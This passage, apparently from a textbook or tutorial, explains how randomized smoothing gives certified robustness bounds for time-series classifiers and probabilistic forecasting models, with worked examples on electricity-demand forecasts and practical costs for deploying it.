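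### Limits on how far a forecast can move

Smoothing suits numerical series better than text, because random noise added to a reading gives another valid reading. For a classifier with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the label can't change as long as the perturbation's length stays below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the top two labels' shares of the vote and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a vote of 92% to 8%, $R$ is about 0.14. Attacks on time-series classifiers often change every value by up to 0.1. Over 100 values, such a change has a length of 1, seven times what the guarantee covers.

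A guarantee for a forecasting model has to limit how far an attack can move the forecast, since there is no class label to protect. In 2022, Yoon and colleagues adapted smoothing to models that predict a probability distribution over future values. They proved a limit on the distance between the distributions forecast with and without the attack.

The idea is easier to follow for a single number. The system adds noise to the look-back window many times and averages the resulting forecasts. If every forecast lies between $a$ and $b$, a perturbation $\delta$ can shift the average by at most

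$$(b-a)\Big(2\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\Big)-1\Big)$$

The reasoning is the same as for the vote. The noisy versions of the original and altered windows largely overlap, and only the part that doesn't overlap can affect the average.

Suppose forecasts of electricity demand always lie between 400 and 600 megawatts, and an attacker changes 25 readings by 2 megawatts each. The perturbation has a length of $\sqrt{25\times 2^2}=10$. With noise of 20 megawatts, the forecast can move by at most about 39 megawatts. With noise of 50 megawatts, the limit falls to about 16 megawatts, but the model has to forecast from much noisier data. If the attacker changes 96 readings, the limit with 20 megawatts of noise nearly doubles, to about 75 megawatts.

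Smoothing can only remove sudden jumps in how a model responds. In the linear model with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the noise cancels out in the average, so raising both inputs by 1 still raises the forecast by 0.9. If demand forecasts should follow recent readings, an attacker who controls the readings will always have some influence, and a defence that removed all of it would make the forecasts useless.

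Smoothing doesn't need access to a model's parameters, so a company could also apply it to a pretrained forecasting model it has downloaded. The company would have to run the model perhaps 100 times for each forecast, and the forecasts might be poor if the model wasn't trained on such noise. Further training on noisy windows could help, but would take extra compute. With or without that training, the company would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data before relying on the guarantee.
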